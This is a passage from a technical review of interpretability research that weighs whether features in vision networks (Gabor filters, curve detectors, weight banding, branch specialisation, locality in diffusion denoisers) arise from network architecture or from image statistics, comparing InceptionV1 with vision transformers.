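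where E is an average over patches and p is an assumed distribution for each output, more peaked than a Gaussian. The first term prevents two filters from becoming the same, since the determinant would then be zero. The second favours outputs that are usually close to zero and occasionally large. Most of the filters that the method learned from 12×12 patches were localised and oriented.

The two methods are closely related. Olshausen and Field point out that their penalty S can be read as the negative logarithm of a probability distribution for independent coefficients, and −log p plays the same role in Bell and Sejnowski's method. The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were unrelated.

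Using small patches also imposes some locality. No filter in these experiments could be wider than 16 pixels, and learning one set of filters from patches cut at many positions resembles sharing weights across an image. But most filters covered only part of the patch, even though neither objective uses information about which pixels are close together. Using patches can't by itself explain why the filters were smaller than the patch, because principal components computed on patches fill the whole patch.

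This is good evidence that the Gabor filters in InceptionV1's first layer don't depend on convolution. Neither method used labels or multiple layers. But both explicitly optimized for sparse or independent outputs, whereas InceptionV1 was trained to classify, so it could have learned the same filters for another reason. The evidence is much weaker for curve detectors, because both methods learn only a single layer of linear patterns, and Olshausen and Field left the nonlinear responses found at later stages of the visual system as an open problem.

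### Local filters in a fully connected network

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, came closer to the situation of a classifier. They trained a two-layer network on a labelled task, and every neuron in its first layer had a separate weight for every pixel of a 28×28 image. The images were synthetic. To make one, they drew a smooth random pattern z from a Gaussian distribution whose correlations depended only on distance, and then passed each pixel through a saturating function ψ:

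x = ψ(g · z) / Z(g)

Here Z(g) keeps the variance at one. A large gain g pushes most pixels towards one of two extremes, which produces sharp edges, while a small gain leaves the image almost Gaussian. The network had to distinguish images with a correlation length of a tenth of the image's width from those with a correlation length of a fifth.

A network with 100 hidden neurons reached more than 98% accuracy, and about half of those neurons developed localised filters. Ingrosso and Goldt measured localisation with the inverse participation ratio,

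IPR(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ wᵢ²)²

which equals 1 if a single pixel has all the weight and 1/784 if all 784 pixels have equal weight. The ratio became large for the localised filters and stayed very small for the other half, which were combinations of a few waves. In networks with more neurons, the centres of the localised filters spread out to cover the whole image. In a one-dimensional version of the task, the filters also strongly resembled those of a convolutional network trained on it. The network had thus learned both local filters and something close to weight sharing.

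As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on new images drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose covariance matched that of the original images in each class. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but the network learned combinations of waves and no localised filters. Since the correlations were identical, the localised filters must have come from higher-order statistics in the original images.

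They traced the cause in a model with a single neuron, whose weights change during training roughly as

dw/dt = b · Cw + c · ΔT(w, w, w)

The coefficients b and c vary during training, C is the covariance matrix, and the full equation averages over the two classes. ΔT is the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the average products of four pixels that pairwise correlations don't explain. For Gaussian images, ΔT is zero, and the remaining term leads to a filter made of a few waves. For images with sharp edges, the filter became more localised as the gain increased. Removing the second term, which contains ΔT, stopped the filter from localising on these images.

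It is less clear how far this carries over to photographs. The synthetic images had exactly the same statistics at every position, and their edges distinguished them from the Gaussian controls. The task also depended directly on spatial correlation. In one experiment with a fixed training set, the network learned from 40 million 20×20 images (100,000 per pixel), more than thirty times the number of photographs in ImageNet. Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that fully connected networks do not develop convolutional structure in ordinary image classification, and that earlier attempts to obtain it needed pruning or special regularisation. This makes it doubtful that the Gabor filters Olah and colleagues attribute to fully connected networks appear reliably at every position.

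The experiment is therefore evidence of what image statistics can produce given enough data. A convolutional network has local, repeated filters from the start, so it could learn the same features from far fewer examples.

### Novel images from built-in locality

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, have provoked a more direct dispute about the origin of locality. During training, the network receives an image with added noise and learns to predict the clean image. If y is the noisy image, rescaled so that it equals the clean image plus noise of variance σ², the prediction with the lowest squared error on a finite training set x₁, x₂, … is

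f(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The optimal denoiser outputs a weighted average of the training images, in which those closest to the noisy image y count most. As the noise approaches zero, the nearest training image gets all the weight. A network that learned this denoiser perfectly could only reproduce its training images, yet real diffusion models generate new ones.

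Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the novelty to the locality and shift equivariance of convolutional networks. They derived the best denoiser that satisfies both constraints. For pixel q, with y_q denoting the window of the noisy image around q, it is

f_q(y) = Σ_p w_p · p(0), with w_p proportional to exp(−‖y_q − p‖² / 2σ²)

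where p runs over all windows of the same size in all training images, and p(0) is the central pixel of such a window. Each pixel moves towards the centres of the training patches that best match its surroundings. Distant pixels can follow patches from different photographs, so the finished image is a mosaic.

In the simplest example, the training set has two images, one all black and one all white. The optimal denoiser can produce only these two. The local denoiser can produce any black-and-white image in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the 3×3 window around it. The number of such images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Equivariance without locality would add only shifted copies of the training images.

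Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula against two trained convolutional networks, a ResNet and a U-Net (a network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again). They gave the formula and each network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures using r², which is 1 for a perfect match and can be negative for a very poor one. On CIFAR10, the median was 0.90 for both networks, although the paper's abstract gives 0.95 for the best model. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the medians were 0.94 for the ResNet and 0.89 for the U-Net. The formula also predicted some of the networks' mistakes on pictures of clothing, such as trousers with three legs. At late stages the windows were less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture could become a leg without information about how many legs were already there.

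These predictions of individual images are impressive, but Kamb and Ganguli calibrated the window size on the trained networks at each noise level instead of predicting it. The window started wide and shrank as the noise decreased, although the architecture stayed the same. Convolution sets the window's maximum size, so it can't by itself explain why the networks used a much smaller one at some noise levels.

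### The same locality from pixel correlations

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the window comes from the training images. They started with the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that is restricted to weighted sums of pixels. For images with mean zero, it is

f(y) = Wy, with W = U · diag(λᵢ² / (λᵢ² + σ²)) · Uᵀ

The columns of U are the principal components of the training images, and λᵢ² is the variance along component i. The filter splits the noisy image into these components, keeps most of each component whose variance is well above the noise, shrinks the others more, and adds them all back together. Row q of W gives the weight of each input pixel in output pixel q, and Lukoianov and colleagues call these weights the sensitivity field. In the worked example of a noisy row, the weights are multiplied by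 0.84 for each pixel of distance at high noise and by 0.26 at low noise. The field narrows as the noise decreases, as the calibrated windows do, although the filter is defined without reference to convolution.

The equation describes only linear denoisers, so Lukoianov and colleagues also measured the sensitivity fields of trained networks. On CIFAR10, they compared a convolutional U-Net with a diffusion transformer, whose attention is not restricted to nearby patches. The two networks had similar fields, which resembled the Wiener filter's. This is evidence that convolution isn't necessary for locality, although the comparison is visual and covers one collection of small photographs. The transformer also divides the image into patches, unlike transformers that take single pixels as input.

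They then kept the U-Net but switched the images to CelebA-HQ, in which all the faces are centred and scaled to the same size. On these images, the sensitivity fields depended on position and were no longer local. For example, the field of a pixel near one eye followed correlations between the two eyes.

In their most convincing experiment, they added a letter W to every CIFAR10 image:

x̂ = x + γcs

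Here s marks the pixels of the letter, c is a random colour for each image and γ sets the strength. The colours average to zero, so the mean image stays the same, but the pixels of the letter now vary together. A U-Net trained from scratch on these images developed a W-shaped sensitivity field at noise levels where the letter's signal was strong enough. In the linear theory, the filter keeps a fraction γ²n / (γ²n + 3σ²) of this signal, where n is the number of pixels in the letter. For a hypothetical letter of 100 pixels with γ = 0.1, the fraction is one half when σ² is 1/3. A faint pattern can have a large effect because many pixels carry it together.

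The architecture was the same and only the images differed, so the images must have caused the change. The U-Net's convolutional design did not force its sensitivity to be local.

### How well each account fits

Lukoianov and colleagues also compared several formulas with the pictures generated by a trained U-Net without attention. They tested the optimal denoiser, the Wiener filter, the formula of Kamb and Ganguli, and a combined model. The combined model keeps the weighted average over training images but compares only pixels to which the Wiener filter gives enough weight. The table gives the mean r² over 128 pictures. Its last row compares the network with another of the same design, trained from a different random start.

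| Model | CIFAR10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Local, equivariant formula of Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Combined model of Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second trained network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The combined model performed best of the formulas on all three collections. The Wiener filter did better than Kamb and Ganguli's formula on CIFAR10 and MNIST but slightly worse on CelebA-HQ, although the paper claims that the filter outperformed all earlier methods based on the optimal denoiser. On MNIST, every formula scored far below the second trained network, so pairwise correlations leave much of what these networks do unexplained.

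The exact figures are uncertain because they vary between tests. Kamb and Ganguli report a median of 0.90 for their formula on a CIFAR10 U-Net, whereas Lukoianov and colleagues report a mean of 0.30 for the same formula on their own CIFAR10 U-Net. Comparing a median with a mean might explain part of this gap, and the networks also differed, but the gap is too large to ignore. The Wiener filter scored 0.67 on CIFAR10 in a smaller test with 16 pictures, compared with 0.41 in the main test.

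The combined model also has an adjustable setting, the cut-off for deciding which pixels matter. The cut-off was 2% of the largest weight for most image collections and 0.5% for MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images. Raising it from 0.5% to 5% increased the fit on CIFAR10 from 0.40 to 0.77. The Wiener filter gives the general shape of the field from the images alone, but where the field ends depends on the chosen cut-off.

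The two accounts conflict less than the papers' claims suggest. Kamb and Ganguli explain how a denoiser with local windows assembles new images, and the later experiments don't refute this. The combined model uses the same mechanism but derives the windows from the images. Kamb and Ganguli's formula also predicted the output of a U-Net with attention layers fairly well, with a median r² of 0.77 on CIFAR10, compared with 0.48 for the optimal denoiser. The formula can thus describe a network whose architecture doesn't impose locality, which makes more sense if the images themselves favour local solutions.

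The dispute over equivariance is similar. Lukoianov and colleagues dropped it from their model and found that restoring it brought no improvement. Kamb and Ganguli found that it helped predict both of their networks on three collections, but not the U-Net on a collection of small celebrity faces. For the U-Net on those faces, a formula that compared patches only with training patches from the same position fitted better. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in all of these pictures, so position is informative. The U-Net's receptive field can cover the whole picture, including the borders, and the network apparently used the borders to determine each pixel's position.

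The ResNet trained on the same faces could not do this. Its receptive field is at most 17×17 pixels in a 32×32 image, so pixels near the centre get no information from the borders in a single step. The equivariant formula fitted the ResNet better, with a median r² of 0.96, and the ResNet's faces were less structured than the U-Net's. Both networks were convolutional and learned from the same images, so the difference must come from something else in their design, most plausibly the size of the receptive field.

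## Which circuits findings depend on details of the network's design?

The ResNet and the U-Net trained on celebrity faces differed in several parts of their design, so comparing them suggests a cause without isolating it. Two articles in the Circuits series, on weight banding and branch specialisation, came closer to isolating causes by changing one part of a network, or its training images, and retraining it.

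### How the stripes become visible

In a network's first layer, each position in a filter has three weights, one per colour, so researchers can display the filter as a small picture. In a late layer, each position has hundreds of weights, one for each channel of the layer below. Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compress these with a form of non-negative matrix factorisation. For a single neuron, it approximates the weight from channel c at position p as

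w(p, c) ≈ A(p, 1) · B(1, c) + A(p, 2) · B(2, c) + A(p, 3) · B(3, c)

Each B is a pattern of weights over the channels, and A gives the amount of each pattern at position p. The amounts can't be negative, so they can serve as levels of red, green and blue. Two positions with the same colour have roughly the same weights over the channels.

Filters in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1 show horizontal stripes when visualised, with colours that are nearly constant along each row and change from one row to the next. Petrov and colleagues, who describe the stripes in *Weight Banding*, at first took them for a bug because the filters looked so uniform and so unlike those in the rest of the network. The stripes mean that a filter's response depends strongly on the vertical arrangement of features but hardly at all on their horizontal position. Petrov and colleagues proposed that the network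 learns these filters to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise destroy.

### How a banded filter could preserve vertical position

InceptionV1 ends with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's grid with its mean. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this to replace large fully connected layers, partly because it has no weights and so cannot overfit. AlexNet instead connects its last grid directly to a fully connected layer, whose weights vary strongly with height in the image.

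Averaging a channel over the whole image discards the positions where it was active. Suppose channel S responds to sky and channel G to grass, on a grid with seven rows numbered from the top. In an upright landscape, S is 1 in rows 1 to 4 and G is 1 in rows 5 to 7. When the picture is turned upside down, G is 1 in rows 1 to 3 and S is 1 in rows 4 to 7. The averages are 4/7 for S and 3/7 for G in both cases, so a classifier that receives only these averages cannot distinguish the two pictures.

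Now add a channel with a banded filter:

h(y) = max(0, S(y − 1) + G(y + 1) − 1)

This channel responds where the row above is sky and the row below is grass. In the upright landscape, it is 1 in rows 4 and 5 and averages 2/7. In the inverted one, it is 0 everywhere. The channel's average now depends on the vertical arrangement, so information about that arrangement survives the pooling.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues confirmed in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) that position can pass through global average pooling in this general way. They placed a small photograph somewhere on a black grid and trained a network to predict the photograph's location directly from the pooled channels. The network was 100% accurate, even with 49 possible locations. Because it was trained to predict location, the result shows only that pooled channels can carry position, not that ordinary classifiers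 use banded filters to carry it.

### Rotating the images and removing the pooling

Petrov and colleagues tested their proposal on a simplified network. It had six groups of convolutional layers separated by pooling steps, then global average pooling down to 512 values and a fully connected layer with 1,001 outputs. When they trained it on ImageNet, bands reliably formed in the last convolutional layer, and usually in the two layers before it.

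Petrov and colleagues then rotated the training images by 90 degrees, and the bands became vertical. The network's design had not changed, and random initial weights favour neither direction, so the direction of the bands must depend on the images. They did not identify which property of ImageNet is responsible. A plausible candidate is that photographs have a consistent top and bottom, with sky above ground and heads above legs, whereas most scenes look equally natural when flipped left to right.

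In another version they removed the global average pooling, so the final layer received all 7×7 positions separately, and the bands disappeared. This version also needed 49 times as many weights in the fully connected layer and overfitted the training images, which could conceivably have affected the filters too.

An intermediate version averaged along each row but kept the seven rows separate, which required only seven times as many weights. The bands disappeared from the last convolutional layer, as the proposal predicts, because the final average no longer erased vertical position. But the layer before it had clear bands, much like those in the last layer of the original version. Petrov and colleagues found this surprising. The earlier pooling steps may also encourage bands, or bands may have some further use; the experiment does not distinguish these possibilities.

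| Final step of the simplified network | Upright photographs | Photographs turned by 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling | Horizontal bands | Vertical bands |
| Averaging along rows only | Bands only before the last layer | Not reported |
| No pooling | No bands | Not reported |

These results suggest that the architecture's effect depends on the images. Global average pooling discards both horizontal and vertical position, so it cannot explain why the filters preserve only vertical position. Vertical position is informative in photographs, but encoding it in the convolutional filters is less useful when a network keeps all positions until its final layer.

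However, the evidence for the images' role is incomplete. The experiment shows that the images determine the direction of the bands, but it doesn't show that bands require photographs, because a photograph turned by 90 degrees still has one direction that is more informative than the other. A better test would be to train on photographs turned by random angles. If the explanation is right, the filters should then have no consistent stripes in either direction.

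Petrov and colleagues repeated both changes in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, training each network from scratch. Turning the images changed the bands in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19 kept bands that looked fairly similar to the originals. Pooling just before the fully connected layers is therefore an important cause of the bands in some networks, but it isn't necessary in every design. Several other modifications to the simplified network left its bands in place, which makes it less likely that just any disturbance to training would have removed them.

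### Which features gather in which branch

A branch is a sequence of layers that runs alongside others and cannot use their results until a later layer combines the outputs. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues designed AlexNet with two branches in its first two layers so they could split the work between two graphics processors. They noticed that black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one branch and detectors of broad patches of colour in the other.

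*Branch Specialization* reports that this division reappears when AlexNet is retrained. It also appears in other architectures whose first few layers have two branches, including when they are trained on Places instead of ImageNet. AlexNet's two branches have filters of the same size, so neither the architecture nor the images favour a particular branch for colour. Small differences in the random initial weights presumably determine which branch gets colour. Voss and colleagues suggest that training then amplifies the difference. If a branch's second layer uses colour, colour features in its first layer become more useful, and having more of them makes it easier for the second layer to build further colour features.

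InceptionV1 has nine blocks with four branches each, and the clearest specialisation is in the small branches with 5×5 filters. In the layer mixed3a, that branch has 32 of the 256 neurons but contains all nine detectors that distinguish colour from black and white. If those nine detectors were placed at random, the chance that all of them would fall in this branch is

(32/256) · (31/255) · … · (24/248)

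which is less than 1 in 10⁸. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch has 96 of 480 neurons and contains all thirty curve-related features, including circles, spirals and S-shapes. The chance of this is less than 1 in 10²⁰. The branch also has more than its share of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which use some of the same components as curves. In mixed4a, the corresponding branch seems to specialise in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but Voss and colleagues had no full classification of that layer and gave no estimate.

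The researchers chose these groups after inspecting the neurons, so the calculated probabilities are too small. But even if they had considered ten thousand combinations of features and branches, the chance of finding a result as extreme as the one in mixed3a would have been less than 1 in 10,000. Random placement is therefore not a credible explanation. The calculation cannot show whether the division into branches or some other property of the 5×5 branch caused the clustering.

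Filter size may contribute to which features form in the 5×5 branch, but it cannot be the whole explanation. A larger filter covers more of a curve, which could explain why curve detectors form there. However, Voss and colleagues point out that the 5×5 branch contains the colour detectors in mixed3a and the curve detectors in mixed3b, even though the two layers are adjacent and have fairly similar features.

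Later evidence leaves open whether a branch's filter size affects which features it specialises in. Bozoukov trained sparse autoencoders on the layers mixed4a to mixed4e and found that the 5×5 branches often specialised in animals from mixed4b onwards. Some features in mixed4b and mixed4c, for example, responded to animals facing left or right. If similar features keep appearing in branches with the same filter size, the size could well be part of the reason. But the specialisation was only partial. In one circuit, the 5×5 branch supplied about 40% of an animal feature's strength, which is more than its share of the neurons.

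This also matters for the counts in earlier layers, because they include only individual neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found additional curve features that a search through single neurons cannot find. "All thirty" therefore does not mean that the 5×5 branch has every curve feature in the layer.

### Similar groups in networks without branches

Voss and colleagues suspected that branches reveal groups that exist anyway. They looked for such groups between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They took the absolute value of every weight W between these layers, since an inhibitory connection is as much a connection as an excitatory one, and applied singular value decomposition:

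|W| = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each term combines a pattern uₖ over the first layer's neurons with a pattern vₖ over the second layer's, and σₖ measures how much that combination contributes. If colour detectors connect mostly to one set of second-layer neurons and Gabor filters to another, the largest terms should separate the colour detectors from the Gabor filters.

The largest factor did separate colour from black and white in versions of InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet and on Places365. The next factor appeared to be spatial frequency. This suggested that a network with more than two branches might also divide its features by frequency, so Voss and colleagues trained a small network with four branches in its first layer. One branch had high-frequency black-and-white features, another had mostly black-and-white features of medium frequency, and the other two had colour features of medium and low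 frequency.

The successful prediction makes the account more convincing than the decomposition alone would. But it comes from a single network, and the analysis covers only the first two layers. No comparable test shows that curves already form a separate group in a version of mixed3b without branches.

Residual networks provide a less direct example. Each residual block adds its output to a running total, so three blocks applied to x₀ give

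x₃ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + f₃(x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the totals after the first and second blocks. The blocks act partly like parallel branches, because each contributes its own term to the same sum. Voss and colleagues typically saw blocks specialise in very deep networks such as ResNet-152, where the exact order of the blocks may matter less.

A group's existence and its location can therefore have different causes. Colour features can occupy their own branch only if the designers provide branches, and how sharply features separate seems to depend on the branches' size and number. In AlexNet's later layers, for example, Voss and colleagues saw only dozens of small clusters and could not rule out noise. Béna (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that two connected sub-networks took on distinct functions only when extremely few connections joined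 them. This fits the clear division in AlexNet's first two layers, whose branches don't connect to each other until the end of the second layer.

Colour features tend to connect to one another even without branches, and this tendency may come from the images and the task. But all these networks are convolutional, so convolution could be partly responsible. Training the two-branch network on greyscale photographs would test the role of the images more directly. A colour branch could not form, and if the decomposition is a good guide, the branches might divide by frequency instead.

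### Changing one design element at a time

AlexNet lacks weight banding and InceptionV1 has it, but the two networks also differ in depth, filter sizes, branches and final layers. Any one or more of these differences could explain why only InceptionV1 has banding. Petrov and colleagues ruled out most of these explanations by removing the pooling from an otherwise identical network. Changing one design element therefore gives stronger evidence of a cause than comparing two whole architectures. For the same reason, the step-by-step redesign of a residual network into ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows from vision transformers, is more informative than comparing the finished network with a transformer.

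A single design change can have several consequences, as the 49-fold increase in weights shows. Intermediate versions help separate them. For example, averaging along rows removed the bands from the last layer with a much smaller increase in weights. The effect of a change can also depend on the rest of the network, as it did in VGG19, so researchers need to test the change in several architectures before treating the result as general.

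## Do vision transformers learn the same features as InceptionV1?

Weight banding depends on spatial filters in late layers and branch specialisation depends on parallel branches, and a standard vision transformer has neither. But any architecture could in principle detect edges, colours and curves, and transformers trained on photographs do have detectors for all three. It is harder to tell how closely these detectors match InceptionV1's, partly because researchers have mostly examined the two architectures with different tools.

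### The first pictures of transformer features

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, adapted a method that the Circuits group had used on InceptionV1. Their version starts from a noise image and adjusts the pixels to increase one channel's total activity over all patches. In the transformer they studied most, each patch has a vector of 768 numbers in most of the network and 3,072 inside the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately. The method produced recognisable pictures for channels inside the feed-forward layers, but only high-frequency patterns with no recognisable content for channels in the smaller vectors that attention works with. Their explanation for the difference amounts to superposition in the smaller vectors.

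A study of 38 vision transformers of several designs found features for edges and textures in early layers, and features for parts and then whole objects in later layers, much as in convolutional networks.

The activity also stayed local. One feature in the fifth layer responded to the gravel in a photograph but not to the lizard sitting on it, although every patch can draw on every other from the first layer onwards. This fits the evidence from diffusion models that training on images can lead to local solutions. The transformer's design probably also helps keep activity local, because each layer adds its output to the patch's existing vector, so information about a patch stays there unless the network overwrites it. Only the last layer spread information across the whole image. Given a single patch's vector from that layer, the final classifier was 75.75% accurate on average, compared with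 84.20% in normal use. Ghiasi and colleagues compare the last layer's role to the global average pooling at the end of many convolutional networks.

These pictures show that the two architectures progress similarly from simple to complex features. But we can't tell from them whether transformers have curve detectors, because they don't show how a feature's response changes as a curve rotates.

### Labelling features in every layer

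*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a much more systematic search. The researchers studied three transformers: a supervised classifier, CLIP (which learned to match images with captions) and DINOv2 (which learned from images without labels). They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each layer. The residual stream is the running total of vectors to which every layer adds its output. For a patch with vector x, the autoencoder computes

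z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so x̂ approximates x with only k learned directions. The researchers chose autoencoders that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained, but these could still miss a rare or weak feature.

They first checked whether these features were easier to interpret than single neurons. In a blind test, raters saw neurons and features from each layer and judged whether each was interpretable, with "maybe" counting as half. Both the researchers and 16 participants from outside the field scored the features higher than the neurons in every layer. Scores were generally lowest in the middle layers, where some features responded to things such as vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects.

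The researchers then labelled 200 features per layer in each model, or about 6,600 in total. For each feature, they looked at the images and patches that activated it most. The patches were essential in early layers, where a feature often fires on only one or two patches and the whole image gives little clue why. They sorted the features into categories such as line, shape, colour, texture, object and position, with separate categories for features that seemed to have several meanings or none. They also cross-checked one another's labels. In all three models, colour and lines dominated the early layers and objects dominated the later ones.

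The researchers acknowledge that this kind of labelling is subjective and that they may have missed subtle concepts. They also relied on the strongest examples, which can make a feature look purer than it is at ordinary levels of activity. To avoid this, Liv Gorton sampled images across ten levels of activity in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. The "line" category includes both straight and curved lines within a patch, so the question about curves needed a separate test.

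### Curve detectors on a smaller scale

The researchers drew synthetic images in which each patch contained a curve, and varied its angle and curvature. For each feature they plotted the strongest response at every angle, as the Circuits group had done for InceptionV1. Each curve detector in the supervised transformer's second layer responded to a specific angle, and together the detectors covered the full circle. (The paper's labels count layers from zero, so this could be the third layer in ordinary counting.)

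These features each have a single preferred angle, which is good evidence that they respond to curvature. A straight line looks the same after a half turn, so a line detector would respond equally at two opposite angles. These features must therefore distinguish a curve from the same curve bulging the other way.

However, they probably respond to much tighter curves than InceptionV1's detectors do. The supervised transformer's patches are 16 pixels wide, while the curve detectors in mixed3b prefer a radius of about 60 pixels. Across a 16-pixel patch, an arc of that radius departs from a straight line by at most

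60 − √(60² − 8²) = 0.54 pixels

A curve must have a much smaller radius to bend visibly inside one patch. The published plots don't show which radius activates each feature most, because they take the maximum over all curvatures. They also don't show how the features respond to a long curve that crosses several patches.

The transformer has curve detectors in the sense that some of its features respond to curved boundaries at a particular orientation, but nobody has shown that these are the same features as InceptionV1's by Olah and colleagues' strict standard. Still, neither attention nor convolution ties a feature to its rotated copies, so finding a complete set of angles in both architectures suggests that the cause is something else they share, most plausibly training on photographs.

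### Features that follow the patch grid

Some of the transformer's features have no close counterpart in InceptionV1. One feature in its earliest layer detects L-shaped corners only when they are well aligned with the patch grid, and doesn't respond if the same corner straddles several patches.

This follows from the patch step, which is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16 pixels. Any shift that is not a multiple of 16 pixels changes what is inside each patch. A corner measuring 8 × 8 pixels can lie at 16 × 16 offsets from the grid, but it fits inside a single patch at only 9 × 9 of them, or 32%. A convolutional layer that moves its filter one pixel at a time would cover the whole corner at every offset.

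The architecture therefore very likely causes this difference. Training the same transformer with several patch sizes would confirm it, since the failures should move with the patch grid. The transformer's curve detectors are evidence that a network can learn them without convolution's small overlapping filters. They don't show whether it could also learn them without sharing weights across positions, because a transformer applies the same weights to every patch.

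Position features are the other clear difference. Attention by itself ignores the order of the patches. It replaces patch i with

Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ

where q, k and v are vectors that the network computes from each patch's content, and softmax turns the products into weights that add up to one. The sum is the same in whatever order the patches come. Designers therefore add a vector to each patch that encodes its position.

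The 2025 study found many features that depend on this information, as researchers had previously found in language models. To identify them automatically, the researchers calculated how much a feature's activity reveals about position:

I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f))]

Here T is the number of patches, fₚ is how often the feature fires at position p, and f is how often it fires overall. The score is zero for a feature that fires equally often everywhere, and the researchers counted any feature scoring above 0.05 as a position detector. In early layers, these detectors responded to particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers, they covered broader areas and together covered the whole image. Some later features, such as one that responds to the left side of an object, use position detectors from earlier layers.

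Unlike vision transformers, InceptionV1 receives no position vectors. Padding at the borders can still indirectly give a convolutional network some information about position, as it seems to have done for the U-Net trained on celebrity faces.

### Using one instrument on both architectures

InceptionV1's ten curve neurons leave gaps between the angles they cover, while the transformer's autoencoder features leave none. This could be because the Circuits group looked for curve detectors among single neurons rather than autoencoder features.

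Gorton removed part of this problem by training sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. On synthetic curves, some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at angles that no neuron covered. One neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and one feature that still responded to both curves. As she trained for greater sparsity, that feature weakened and the two curve detectors strengthened, which suggests that the neuron was combining separate features.

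The two architectures look more alike when both are studied with autoencoders. But Gorton described her work as a very early report based on examples, and her autoencoders enforced sparsity differently from those in the transformer study. She had also trained her mixed3b autoencoder on the 5×5 branch alone. When she later trained one on all branches together, even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The most concentrated features were disproportionately curve detectors, which supports the earlier account of branch specialisation, but many other features were spread across branches.

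There is a deeper problem with counting detectors. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that InceptionV1's curve neurons and autoencoder features are both partial views of one continuous structure. Their method groups directions into blocks and writes an activation as

x ≈ Σ_g z_g D_g

where each D_g holds several directions instead of one, and only a few blocks are active at a time. A block can represent a quantity that varies continuously, such as the angle of a curve. A single block of 16 directions stayed active for curves at every angle.

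The number of detectors then depends partly on the method. Suppose a network represents the angle θ as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), and a detector for the angle θᵢ fires when cos(θ − θᵢ) is greater than a threshold t. With t = 0.9, each detector covers about 52 degrees, so seven are enough to cover the circle. The same circle takes ten detectors with t = 0.95 and 23 with t = 0.99. An autoencoder with more features and stricter sparsity will tend to divide the circle into narrower arcs.

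As the curve turned, the block's activity combined waves that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. Its structure is therefore more complicated than a circle. The wave that repeats twice is the same after a half turn, so it encodes a curve's orientation but not the direction in which it bulges. Fel and colleagues connect this to neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at two opposite angles.

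The shape of this structure would be better evidence for comparing architectures than the number of detectors. If a transformer's early layers had a curve block with a similar mixture of waves, the two networks would match much more closely than if they only shared having detectors at all angles. Fel and colleagues applied their method to a transformer, DINOv3, but mainly to its final layer, where they found structures for lighting and shadows. They have therefore used the same method on both architectures, but have not compared the same feature in both.

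Other studies use designs that could support such a comparison. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses one autoencoder for several pretrained vision models to search for concepts that different architectures share. This method favours shared features, so it also needs a careful count of the features that only one model uses. In language, *Towards Universality* (2024) compares autoencoder features from a transformer with those from Mamba, which has a different architecture, and reports that most are similar. It also tries to estimate how much of the remaining difference comes from the architecture. An equivalent study of curves would train identical autoencoders on InceptionV1 and a transformer and show both models the same curves. It would also include a second InceptionV1 trained from a different random start, to measure how much disagreement to expect when the architecture stays the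 same.

### Is there a matching curve circuit?

Shared curve detectors don't imply a shared curve circuit. The Circuits group read InceptionV1's circuit directly from its weights.

A transformer's weights are harder to read in this way, because attention decides separately for each image which patches exchange information. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* estimates the connections from gradients instead. The importance of an earlier feature u for a later feature d is

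I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the quantity to explain and u′ is the typical (median) activity of u. The product approximates how much m would change, by way of d alone, if u returned to its typical level.

The researchers traced a feature in layer 3 that responds to the upper half of a round shape. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 contributed to a line detector in layer 1, which contributed to a curve detector in layer 2. Curve and line detectors combined to produce the feature in layer 3. They consider this mechanistically similar to InceptionV1, where contrast detectors also feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors.

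The steps do occur in the same order, but the comparison leaves out how the parts are arranged. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers combined the effects over all patches. The line detectors could have the same average activity for an arc made of five short lines as for the same five lines scattered at random. A circuit diagram based on averages can't show whether the curve feature requires the lines to form a curve. That requirement is the most distinctive part of InceptionV1's circuit. If the curve fits inside one patch, the transformer may also compute it within that patch's vector, with no counterpart to weights laid out across positions.

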